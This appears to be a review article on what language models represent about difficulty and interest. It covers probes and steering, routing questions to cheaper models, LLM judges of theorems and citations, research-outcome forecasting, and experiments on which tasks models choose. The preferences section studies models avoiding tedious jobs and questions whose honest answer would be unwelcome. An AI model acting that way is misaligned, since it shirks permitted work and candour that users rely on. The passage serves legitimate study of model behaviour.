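Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by adding the direction given by the probe's weights to the model's activations as it worked on 500 MATH problems. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy on problems of every predicted difficulty, while steering towards "hard" mostly lowered it on the medium and hard ones.

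Steering towards "easy" may raise accuracy because it stops the model from repeating itself, rather than because the model does better when it treats problems as easy. In the paper's example, the unsteered model writes "legitim" over and over until it reaches the length limit. With strong steering towards "easy", it writes a short solution with some Python code and gets the right answer. Anything else that stops the repetition could also raise accuracy. The paper doesn't compare the difficulty direction with a random direction of the same strength, so it doesn't show whether the gain has anything to do with difficulty. The researchers steered only this one small model and acknowledge that others may respond differently.

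To find which parts of the model produce the signal, Lee and colleagues examined attention heads, which bring information from earlier words into the current position. In Qwen2.5-7B's last layer, they identified four heads that respond to easy problems and four that respond to hard ones. Weakening the "easy" heads to a tenth of their strength and doubling the strength of the "hard" ones raised the probe's average prediction for level 3 problems from 2.7 to 3.8. Doing the reverse lowered it to 1.6.

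This proves little, because the researchers had picked the heads for their effect on the probe, and the last layer feeds directly into the activations that the probe reads. Their follow-up, with new problems and a newly fitted probe, is a better test. When they tried to make problems look easier to Qwen, changing the selected heads lowered the probe's prediction by 0.14, while changing random heads lowered it by 0.37. When they tried to make problems look harder, the prediction fell slightly. Changing the selected heads worked better in the other two models, though mainly for making problems look easier. The interventions also changed how much the models wrote, but in separate tests Qwen's answers got shorter whether the intervention was meant to make problems look harder or easier, so the changes may simply have disturbed the model.

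Lugoloobi and Russell looked for a link with behaviour by fitting new probes at every training step as a model improved. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each problem several times and learns to favour the attempts that did better than average. Its accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose from 65% to a peak of 76%. The probe for human difficulty on contest maths stayed about as good or improved, while the probe for GSM8K's model-based labels got worse, by up to half in some layers. Even after the researchers removed the overall trend, accuracy tended to be higher at steps where the human-difficulty probe did better, and slightly lower where the GSM8K probe did better.

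The probe results suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens the representation of human difficulty. They come from one training run of one small model, and the model barely changes between neighbouring steps, so the statistical tests overstate the amount of independent evidence. The decline of the GSM8K probe doesn't show whether the model got worse at representing how difficult problems are for the model itself, because the probe's difficulty labels come from other models.

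### Probed and prompted difficulty

Lugoloobi and Russell argue that models represent human difficulty well but struggle to express it, though they never asked their own models to rate a problem. Their claim that prompting fails relies on Ding and colleagues, who had GPT-4 Turbo pick the harder problem in each of 2,000 pairs. Its choices matched people's poorly on the science and common-sense questions, but many of the human participants also said those pairs were hard to rank. The experiment didn't include the contest maths on which the probe reached 0.88. *Learning More from Less* (2026) cites Lugoloobi and Russell and another study for the claim that activations often indicate a model's own difficulty more reliably than its explicit judgements do.

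The most important difference between the two methods may be that a probe learns from hundreds of questions with known difficulties, while prompted models are usually given none, although some of Brant and colleagues' prompts included two labelled examples. When Lee and colleagues moved their probes to MATH without new labels, the correlations fell from above 0.8 to between 0.25 and 0.47, about the same as for prompted ratings. Prompted methods can also do as well as probes when they have labels. Razavi and Powers trained decision trees on a model's ratings of school questions and got correlations of up to 0.87.

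How well difficulty can be predicted also depends heavily on the questions. A predictor based on word frequencies reached 0.72 on contest maths after training on 640 questions, whereas the text model that won the 2024 competition on US medical licensing questions reached only 0.25 after training on 466. Neither method reads a model's judgement of difficulty, so the difference suggests that the difficulty of contest maths is much easier to predict. Medical students sitting a licensing exam are all at a similar stage, and the exam's rules discourage wording that gives difficulty away, while the contests have entrants of very different ages and abilities. A probe fitted to the medical questions might do no better than a prompted rating.

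A fair test would use the same model, questions and labelled examples for both probing and prompting. The probe would use the labels to fit its weights. The prompted model could use them to write a guide, as Opus 5 did for Xiong and colleagues, or to learn how to combine ratings of several features. The test should include pairwise comparisons, which usually beat direct ratings. Xiong and colleagues' pairwise prompt names the group taking the exam and shows the correct answers to both questions, so the probe should be fitted to activations from a prompt with the same information.

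Each method would then rank new questions from the same exam by difficulty, alongside predictors that use only the questions' words or topic. The researchers would repeat the test on a second exam without new labels. If the probe ranked the questions most accurately on both exams, the model would probably have a general representation of human difficulty that its ratings don't reflect. If the probe did best only on the first, it would more likely have learned patterns specific to that exam. The medical exams USMLE and PANCE would make a good pair, because results from prompting models already exist for both.

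### Sending questions to cheaper models

A probe can be useful even if it mostly detects topic and vocabulary. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to decide which model should answer each question. They had five options: GPT-OSS-20B at its three levels of effort, and two 7-billion-parameter models. A probe for each option estimated its chance of success, and the system chose the option with the highest value of

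estimated chance of success − λ × cost

Each option's cost is a typical figure, rescaled from 0 to 1. A larger λ gives more weight to saving money. Every model has to read the question before the system can choose, but reading is cheap compared with writing an answer. The table shows results for the MATH test problems, with five attempts at each.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
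| Always GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Probes, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probes, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect knowledge of which options succeed | 95.7% | $6.44 |

With λ at 0.10, the system matches high effort at about 70% lower cost, but medium effort alone gets most of that saving. The probes add 0.7 percentage points of accuracy over medium effort and cost 7% more. The result with λ at 0 is more impressive, because the system beats every option used alone and still costs a third less than high effort. On GSM8K, the probes gave no advantage over sending every question to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last row shows how much the system could gain from better estimates of success, although some of that gain comes from knowing which attempts succeeded by luck.

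Probes can also help decide how many times a single model should attempt a question. A common way to improve accuracy is to have the model answer 40 times and take the most frequent answer. Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, trained a probe to tell the easiest MATH problems from the hardest. If the probe classifies a question as easy, the model answers once. Otherwise, it keeps answering until its recent answers agree. On 500 MATH problems, Gemma 3 4B averaged 5.2 attempts per problem, 87% fewer than 40, without losing accuracy. A simpler method, which has no probe and stops when the answers agree, averaged 10.6, so most of the reduction is possible without a probe. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) likewise estimates difficulty from activations before the model writes an answer, and uses the estimate to decide how much reasoning a question should get.

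### Interest and elegance

Nobody appears to have published a probe for interestingness or the elegance of a problem or proof. The closest work concerns other judgements of quality. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested whether activations contain information about the novelty of research ideas, and found more of it while models were reasoning than while they were writing their response. *Activations as Features* (2025) fitted probes to essay quality, and *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) fitted them to aesthetic qualities of images, such as lighting and colour.

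A shortage of labels may be one reason. The difficulty probes needed hundreds of labelled questions, while Mishra and colleagues collected interest ratings for only 18 human-written problems and 24 generated ones. Labels are plentiful for theorems, though, because mathematicians have long chosen which results to name and cite. A probe for interest would also need a control for difficulty. Models give the two nearly the same ratings, and difficulty is easy to predict from activations, so a probe that seems to detect interest could be detecting difficulty instead. Researchers could check for this by comparing problems that people find equally hard but not equally interesting.

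## Model judgements compared with what researchers single out

Mathematicians and scientists name, list or cite some results and not others, and these choices are a noisy record of what they value. Researchers test a model against this record by having it score or compare results, then checking whether the ones people singled out tend to rank higher. Such a test can cover thousands of results, far more than the surveys of interest ratings did.

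A fair test should compare results only within a field, because fields differ in how they name and cite results. If it uses citations, it should also compare only papers from the same period, because older papers have had longer to collect them. Finally, it should rule out that the model simply remembers which results became famous.

### Theorems that mathematicians mark, list and name

Gangloff tested models on Mathlib, a library of mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every proof. The test covered about 237,000 theorems, most of them minor. Mathlib's contributors single some out in three ways, and the three resulting groups barely overlap. They mark 3,205 theorems as main results at the top of a file. They link others from four lists, including one of 100 famous theorems and an undergraduate curriculum. Their comments also refer to 1,684 by a name, such as Fermat's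 little theorem.

Gangloff compared two ways of predicting these choices. One is a formula that weights 15 features available as soon as the theorem is proved. They include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the length of the longest chain of earlier results behind the proof, the range of mathematical areas it draws on, and how low a probability a language model assigns to the wording. Gangloff fitted the weights to the choices made in some files and tested them on others.

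The other is a language-model judge, Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024. It rated how significant or central working mathematicians would consider each theorem, from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. Gangloff hid the theorems' names from it.

The table gives the AUROC for each group. Gangloff compared theorems only with others from the same area of mathematics.

| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named |
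|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Use in later proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge, shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The judge's performance is fairly close to the formula's, even though only the formula learned from these choices. Combining the two works better than using either alone, so they pick up partly different things. Adding how often later proofs use a theorem doesn't improve the formula. A program that explores mathematics can therefore estimate a theorem's interest without waiting to see whether anyone uses it.

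An AUROC of 0.783 has limited practical use here because only about 1.4% of the theorems are marked. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, the top-scoring tenth would contain about 40% of the marked theorems, but only about 6% of the theorems in that tenth would be marked. Some of the others may be interesting too, but a person would still have many theorems to read.

The formula favours theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, rely on a deep chain of earlier results and draw on several areas. These features measure how much mathematics a theorem rests on rather than how elegant it is. As Gangloff points out, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines. The windmill problem also has a short proof that needs almost no earlier results, so the formula would probably rank it low.

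A theorem's difficulty for a model is a weak predictor of whether people single it out. Gangloff had DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that writes Lean proofs, attempt 8,539 theorems 32 times each. It solved 8% of the singled-out theorems at least once, compared with 18% of ordinary theorems of similar length from the same file or area and 38% of random theorems. But its success rate alone predicted which theorems were singled out with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.56. Adding the success rate to the other features raised the AUROC by about 0.01.

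### Knowing the canon

The comparison in the table slightly favours the formula, which uses information about the proof. When Gangloff showed the judge the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, its AUROCs rose by 0.03 to 0.05, to 0.761 for marked theorems, 0.820 for listed ones and 0.794 for named ones. On the same theorems, the formula reached 0.748, 0.775 and 0.812. Of these three differences, only the judge's lead on listed theorems is larger than the noise.

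Gangloff attributes this lead to knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach and survey. The lead was about the same on every list. If the judge were just remembering famous statements, the lead should have been largest on the lists of landmark theorems and disappeared on the undergraduate curriculum. The judge also did slightly worse than the formula on named theorems, which are famous almost by definition.

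This argument doesn't fully rule out memory. Undergraduate textbooks repeat the same theorems, so a model that relied on memory would do well on the curriculum too, and it could still recognize a theorem from its statement when the name was hidden. The judge also predicted later additions to the lists well, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.89, but many of these were classical results that its training data could have covered before they were added.

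Memory is easier to rule out with new research papers. Gangloff took 1,418 maths papers posted after the judge's release and checked whether it rated the results stated in each paper's introduction higher than the paper's other results. The AUROC was 0.702, slightly higher than the 0.674 for comparable papers from 2010 to 2018, so the judge doesn't depend on having read the papers. These AUROCs are lower than those for Mathlib partly because the comparison is harder. The judge has to distinguish a paper's main theorem from other results that the authors also thought worth stating, rather than from thousands of minor lemmas.

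The judge was worse at predicting which numbered results later papers would cite, with an AUROC of 0.591. A simple rule reached 0.625 using only whether the authors stated a result in the introduction and whether they called it a theorem, proposition, corollary or lemma. The rule has an unfair advantage because many readers see only the introduction and cite what they find there. Adding the judge's ratings and the other features to the rule raised the AUROC by 0.025.

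### How much of the taste is shared

Mathematicians might value such different things that no single ranking could serve them all. Gangloff tested this by fitting one set of weights to the marked, listed and named theorems together and comparing it with separate weights for each group. The measure is the share of the above-chance AUROC that survives the switch:

share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with own weights − 0.5)

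This ratio is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%, for marked theorems, 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones.

These shares are slightly inflated, because the shared weights were fitted to all three groups, including the one they were predicting. A stricter test applies weights fitted to one group to a different group. By the same formula, Gangloff's results then give shares of 73% to 95%, so most of the taste is still common to the groups. The lowest share is for predicting marked theorems with weights fitted to named ones. A program that learned only from named theorems would therefore lose about a quarter of the signal for the main results of ordinary files.

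Mathematicians' preferences don't seem to differ by area, at least not in ways these features can detect. Weights fitted to a single area predicted the choices in that area slightly worse than weights fitted to all of Mathlib, partly because a single area provides fewer examples. Individual mathematicians do differ. Gangloff split each of 500 prolific authors' papers in half and found that an author's preferences in the two halves had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with about 0.05 for random sets of papers from the author's field. But allowing for an author's taste improved the AUROC by only 0.008.

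The weights from Mathlib also worked on part of Metamath, a formal library built by a different community. They predicted which of its theorems were on the list of 100 famous ones almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath (an AUROC of 0.769 compared with 0.778). They did worse than guessing (0.416) on theorems that are named but not after a person. Most of these are elementary rules, such as the commutative law, that people name because they refer to them constantly, so a name isn't always a sign of interest.

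### Near-copies and new definitions

The models are much worse at choosing between versions of the same theorem, which a program that generates theorems will often have to do. For 1,467 theorems that researchers had singled out, Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants, and kept those a prover could prove. With the trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the original theorem first 45% of the time, compared with 26% for a random choice.

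The features appeared to do better, at 62%, but most of their success came from a leak. One feature measures how predictable a statement is from the text before it in the file, and people wrote that text to lead up to the real theorem. Without such features, the formula ranked the real theorem first in 33% of all the groups, compared with 21% for a random choice. This small advantage didn't carry over to new kinds of variant. When Gangloff left special cases out of the fitting and used a still smaller set of features, the formula ranked the special case above the real theorem 84% of the time.

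Definitions are also hard to judge in advance. Mathlib's files list their main definitions as well as their main theorems, and the judge's AUROC for the definitions was only 0.549. The features reached 0.609, and use in later proofs reached 0.677. Much of a definition's value lies in the theorems it makes possible, which may not exist yet when someone proposes it. Gangloff suggests that a program could keep a new definition provisionally and test what can be done with it.

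### Predicting citations

Citations give a similar record for whole papers in every science. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two papers would have more citations. They built 720,341 pairs, each made up of two preprints from the same subfield and about the same date. A model read both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned about them and picked a paper, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for picking the more cited one. In each of the 1,000 test pairs, the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more.

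Each model judged every test pair twice, with the order swapped, and a pair counted as correct only if the model was right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that guessed once and kept the same choice would score 50%. The table gives scores for some of the models, as the percentage of pairs each got right.

| Model | Computer science | Maths | Physics | Other fields | Overall |
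|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 73.4 | 79.9 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 83.5 | 89.7 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 58.1 | 71.1 | 51.8 | 55.8 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 78.6 | 82.8 | 74.1 | 75.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87.5 | 84.8 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 81.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 73.0 | 76.0 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 68.7 |

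Tong and colleagues emphasise that their best judge beats all the frontier models they tested. But it leads GPT-5.4 by only 1.1 points, well within sampling error for 1,000 pairs, and GPT-5.4 did better in computer science. The more striking result is that a general-purpose model matches a judge trained on hundreds of thousands of examples. GPT-5.4 may have benefited from having already read about papers in the test that became well known.

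Some of the improvement in the smallest models has little to do with taste. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 5%, far below the 25% that guessing would give, to 62%. Before training, it may have been picking by position or failing to answer properly, which training presumably fixed too.

The trained judges kept their advantage on papers from 2025, later than any they trained on. Qwen3-30B scored 83% on these, compared with 72% before training, and the gains remained when Tong and colleagues used only papers that appeared after a model's release. Training on computer science alone also helped in other fields, raising Qwen3-30B's score from 64% to 71% in physics and from 80% to 83% in maths. These gains are a bit over a third of those from training on every field, although the computer-science training set was also much smaller.

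### Fame, fashion and finished results

A paper can collect citations because its authors are famous or its topic is fashionable. The judge sees no author names, but it may still recognise a well-known group's work. In one example, the judge correctly predicts that a paper on the training method Group Sequence Policy Optimization will have more citations than a paper on generating training data. Its stated reason is that optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer. But the first paper is by the team that develops the Qwen models, which many researchers use, and that could explain the citations just as well.

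Tong and colleagues controlled for fame by using 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer-science academic and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year. They controlled for topic by using 245 pairs of papers with very similar content. Training still improved the two Qwen3 judges by 8 to 12 points on both sets.

The judges must therefore have learned something besides which academics are famous and which broad topics are popular. But two papers by the same professor can have different co-authors and get different amounts of publicity, and one of two papers on the same topic may use a more fashionable technique. Some papers are also cited often because they provide a dataset or a convenient survey. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their controls can't remove every bias.

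The judges can also predict other kinds of approval. After training, Qwen3-30B picked the paper with higher review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 88.5% of pairs, up from 76.8%. Its accuracy in predicting which paper got more online attention rose from 78.1% to 86.3%. These results suggest that the judges have a general sense of what people will like, but the objection about fashion still applies, since reviewers and social media users follow fashions too.

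A more basic problem is that abstracts usually report results. A judge told that a method outperformed all the alternatives is assessing finished work, so judging abstracts isn't a full test of research taste.

The wide gaps in citations may also make the test easier than most real choices. In a small, informal experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, working from short summaries of their main ideas. All three were poor at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest. These papers were harder to tell apart because they shared a topic and each had at least 20 citations. When Gemini could read the full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the results, its ranking correlated at about 0.5 with the real one.

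### Training an idea generator on the judge

Tong and colleagues also used their 4B judge to train models to propose research ideas. Each model read the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and wrote several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every pair of ideas, and training rewarded the model for the ideas that won most often.

Three other models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, evaluated the result by voting on which of two ideas had more potential impact. They preferred the trained 30B generator's idea to that of the same model before training for 81.5% of the papers. A generator trained with a judge that had never learned from citations still won 73% of the time. If 50% means no improvement, training with that judge accounts for almost three-quarters of the gain, and learning from citations adds the rest. On papers from later in the year, the figures were 83% and 70.5%, so the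 citation training accounts for a somewhat larger share of the gain there.

It is unclear whether the ideas are any better by human standards, because no researchers rated them and nobody carried them out. Language models tend to make the same errors, as they did when rating exam questions, so the generator may have learned to write ideas that models in general rate highly.

### Predicting which idea will work

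Whether an idea is worth pursuing is a separate question from whether it will succeed, since a fascinating idea can fail and a method that beats its rivals on every test can still interest nobody. Success is easier to check because someone can run the experiment.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models a research goal and descriptions of two methods, without any results. The models had to predict which method did better on most of a set of benchmarks. The pairs came from conference papers, and each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method published after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. The researchers' system searched earlier papers for relevant evidence and passed summaries to a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 older pairs. The system was right on 77% of the test pairs.

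Without this training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with the search. Wen and colleagues describe such results as no better than random guessing. But they, too, required the right answer in both orders, and a model guessing independently each time would do that only 25% of the time. The untrained models may therefore have had some ability that their sensitivity to order hid. Training GPT-4.1 to reason before it answered didn't help, perhaps because the model had to learn from its own poor reasoning.

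To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 25 specialists in natural language processing (NLP). Five specialists in the relevant area judged each of the 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% intervals are about 35% to 63% for the specialists and 50% to 77% for the system. Even the best specialist in each area, chosen after the results were known, reached only 60% on average.

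Individual experts agreed with the majority vote 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if five people voted by tossing coins. The experts hardly agreed on what would work, so there was little shared opinion for a vote to reveal.

The system may have learned shortcuts, such as picking the newer method. Both methods in a pair come from the same paper's comparisons, so one is often the authors' new method and the other an older one, and authors seldom publish a new method that performs worse. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy didn't depend much on whether the newer method won. Adding the names of famous labs to the losing methods also had little effect. They then had a language model suggest other features that the system might be using, such as complex mathematics, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when the winning method had more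 of the feature, and 69% of the time otherwise. The system therefore uses some of these features but doesn't depend on any one of them.

The cleanest test used unpublished projects that researchers had already carried out for another study. Wen and colleagues paired each new idea with its baseline, and the system correctly predicted which would do better in 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 78%). They don't report how often the new idea won. If it lost in about two-thirds of the pairs, always picking the baseline would have been about as accurate.

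### A smaller model and unfamiliar fields

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained much smaller models for a similar task, predicting which of two ideas did better on a particular benchmark. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for NLP benchmarks. They also tested the models on 705 pairs from fields outside NLP and on the pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected. The table again gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right in both orders.

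| Model | NLP leaderboards | Other fields | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with reasoning | 25.3 | 12.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to answer directly | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5, untrained, high reasoning effort | 61.1 | 46.0 | – |

The trained small model beat GPT-5 by 16 points on the NLP leaderboards, but this advantage nearly disappeared in other fields, where the trained models got 46% to 49% right. That may be little better than guessing. On the NLP pairs, the trained models gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time, and a model that was this consistent but picked at random would get about 43% right. We would need to know how consistent the models were in the other fields to tell whether they did better than chance there.

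Mule and colleagues point out that their small model beat the earlier system's 51.4% on the third set, but that figure is for GPT-4.1 without special training. The trained version reached 77%, almost ten points more than the small model, though it had trained on pairs collected in the same way as the test pairs and the small model hadn't.

The reasoning models' explanations for their predictions wouldn't always help a researcher decide which project to fund. The version that did best outside its own field often gave very short explanations, such as that an idea was better because it was "more recent", even though the descriptions included no dates.

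### Matching experts' preferences

Many proposals have no citations or experiments yet. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as people who work in the field. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

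At first, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers still felt strongly confident about after the discussion. The final benchmark includes only the 92 pairs with such confident preferences and a gap of at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences. This estimate serves as a noise ceiling only for clear-cut cases, because researchers hardly agreed on most pairs.

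Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, at 60%. The other 18 scored within the range that chance could produce. With 92 pairs and 19 models, the best score would quite often reach about 60% by luck alone. However, Fable 5 probably has some real ability, because it improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

The projects researchers prefer won't necessarily succeed. The NLP specialists were right only about half the time about which methods would work, so a model could match experts perfectly and still be a poor guide to results. It would save researchers time but repeat their mistakes.

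Some of the models' errors on *TASTE* look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

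## Which tasks models choose when they have a choice

A model can rate a problem as fascinating without having to work on it, so its ratings may not match the tasks it would choose. Economists have the same worry about surveys, because what people say they prefer often differs from what they pick when the choice has consequences. They address this by making the choice binding. Some researchers now do the same with language models by offering a model two tasks and having it carry out the one it picks.

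Choosing a task probably does not give a model the kind of stake a shopper has, since the choice only determines what the rest of its response is about. But the format is practically useful because it measures which work a model takes up when nobody tells it what to do.

### From choices to a scale

Suppose a model chooses 20 times between each pair of three tasks: explaining why the sky is blue, sorting a list of words and recommending a phone. It picks the explanation over the sorting 15 times, the sorting over the phone recommendation 15 times, and the explanation over the phone recommendation 18 times. The Bradley–Terry formula, which turned judgements about exam questions into difficulty scores, gives each task a score so that the gap between two scores predicts how often the model picks one over the other. The odds here are 3 to 1, 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, and because 3 times 3 is 9, one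 set of scores matches all three exactly. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, the explanation gets 191, the sorting 0 and the phone recommendation −191.

Only the differences between scores affect the predicted choices. Adding 1,000 to every score would leave those predictions unchanged, so the scale can't show whether the model would take on any of these tasks if it could decline all three.

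If a model picks task A over task B, B over C, and C over A, no set of scores for the tasks can fit its choices. Researchers measure incoherence by the share of triples that form such cycles. A model that chose at random within each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average.

Models also tend to favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, so the formula needs another term:

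P(first option chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of first − score of second + α)))

A positive α favours the first option. If α were 191 Elo points, the model above would pick the explanation over the sorting 90% of the time when the explanation came first, but 50% of the time when it came second.

### Tedious work

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave binding choices to 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first experiment offered two versions of the same job, one twice as long as the other. Three jobs were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). The researchers compared how often each model picked the shorter version of tedious jobs with how often it did so for creative jobs of the same output length. No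 model had to choose between a tedious job and a creative one.

Models usually picked the shorter version of a job more often when the job was tedious, and this difference tended to be larger in more capable models. The correlation between the difference and a capability index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among the nine that don't reason, which could be due to chance.

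Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but the models may have been picking the version they were more likely to get entirely right. The tedious tasks have right answers, and the prompt told the models not to show any working. Converting 160 temperatures offers twice as many chances to make a mistake as converting 80, whereas an extra metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. A list-copying task would help separate the two explanations, because copying is dull but hard to get wrong.

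### Questions and occupations

The second experiment used 180 questions from Quora, in nine categories, and 20 artificial "leisure" questions. To make the leisure questions, the researchers let models write about any topic, then had a language model invent a question that each piece of writing could answer.

Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all the others, often by hundreds of Elo points. Requests to explain a concept or fix a problem came next, and requests for product recommendations or ethical judgements came near the bottom. The gap between a model's top and bottom categories was typically over 600 points, so it would pick a question from the top category over one from the bottom about 97% of the time. The models largely agreed, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between their orderings of the categories.

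The leisure result is hard to interpret because a language model wrote all the leisure questions and people wrote all the rest. The generator had instructions to imitate casual human questions, but some of its style may have remained, and the models prefer well-written questions. Model-written questions in the other nine categories would show how much of the preference is for the style. The topics may not be especially related to leisure either. One of the researchers' examples, about what is so special about fungi, is a request to explain a concept.

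Wang and colleagues had the models label 514 questions on 15 features to find out what else drives the choices. The table shows the effects of four features, averaged over the models. The last column gives each effect as the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over an otherwise similar one without it.

| Feature of the question | Effect (Elo) | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
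| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Explicitly obscene | −463 | 7% |

Of the 15 features, intellectual appeal is the closest to interestingness. Wang and colleagues single out three other features as preferred by every model: a high potential for helpfulness, good writing and a sophisticated asker. Intellectual appeal may overlap with these, in which case the analysis would credit some of its effect to them.

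In the third experiment, the models chose between work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations. They favoured professional, scientific and technical work over real estate, retail and finance. They agreed with each other less than they did on the Quora questions, with a median rank correlation of 0.53 between their rankings of the industries. The prompt said that the models would receive reference files for some tasks later, but told them to start work at once. A model might therefore have avoided tasks that it couldn't start without a spreadsheet, whatever the industry.

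### Coherence and position

More capable models had more coherent preferences. On the Quora questions, capability had a correlation of −0.67 with the share of cycles and 0.51 with how decided the preferences were. Position bias accounts for part of the trend in cycles, because a model that always picks the first option produces as many cycles as coin flips would when the order is random. Without the models that had a strong position bias, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.60 on the Quora questions and only −0.25 on the work tasks, where it could easily be due to chance.

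The table converts some of the models' position biases into the chance of picking the first of two equally preferred options.

| Model | Quora questions | Work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 99.6% |
| Mistral Large | 20% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 52% |

Mistral Large and Sonnet 4.6 favoured the question listed second but the work task listed first, so a correction for position from one experiment wouldn't work in another. The Elo scores already allow for position, but when a model picks the first option 99.6% of the time, very few of its choices contain any information about the tasks.

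Coherence is also not the same as taste. A model that always picked the question with fewer letters would never produce a cycle.

### Reported motivation, choice and quality

Wang and colleagues did not ask the models to rate the tasks, so their experiments can't show whether ratings and choices agree. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models rated their motivation to do each task from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, they chose one task from each pair and did it.

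The reports were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.88 when models were asked twice, and they predicted choices. When a model chose the same task in both of its attempts at a pair, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other. When it switched, the ratings didn't differ significantly. The relationship is loose, however. The smallest slope Nahum and colleagues report is about 0.016. If that is per point of the scale, as it seems to be, a task rated 50 points higher than the other would be chosen only 69% of the time.

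Reported motivation correlated with the quality of the work, as scored by a language model, at 0.33, so it accounted for about 11% of the variation in quality. This correlation does not necessarily mean that motivation improves the work, because an impossible task can get both a low motivation rating and a poor result. One of the tasks, for example, was to count from one to a billion, which no model can finish.

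Adding a sentence to the same task avoids that problem. When the researchers promised $1,000 for success or threatened punishment, the models reported more motivation and chose the task more often, but their work did not reliably improve. When the added sentence described the effort as futile, the models reported less motivation, chose the task less often and did worse work. But that sentence included the words "there is no point in trying hard", which a model could take as an instruction.

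Nahum and colleagues also collected ratings of interest, challenge and value as components of motivation. These ratings rose and fell together, much as models' ratings of interest and difficulty did for maths problems.

### Developers' tests and the pull of difficulty

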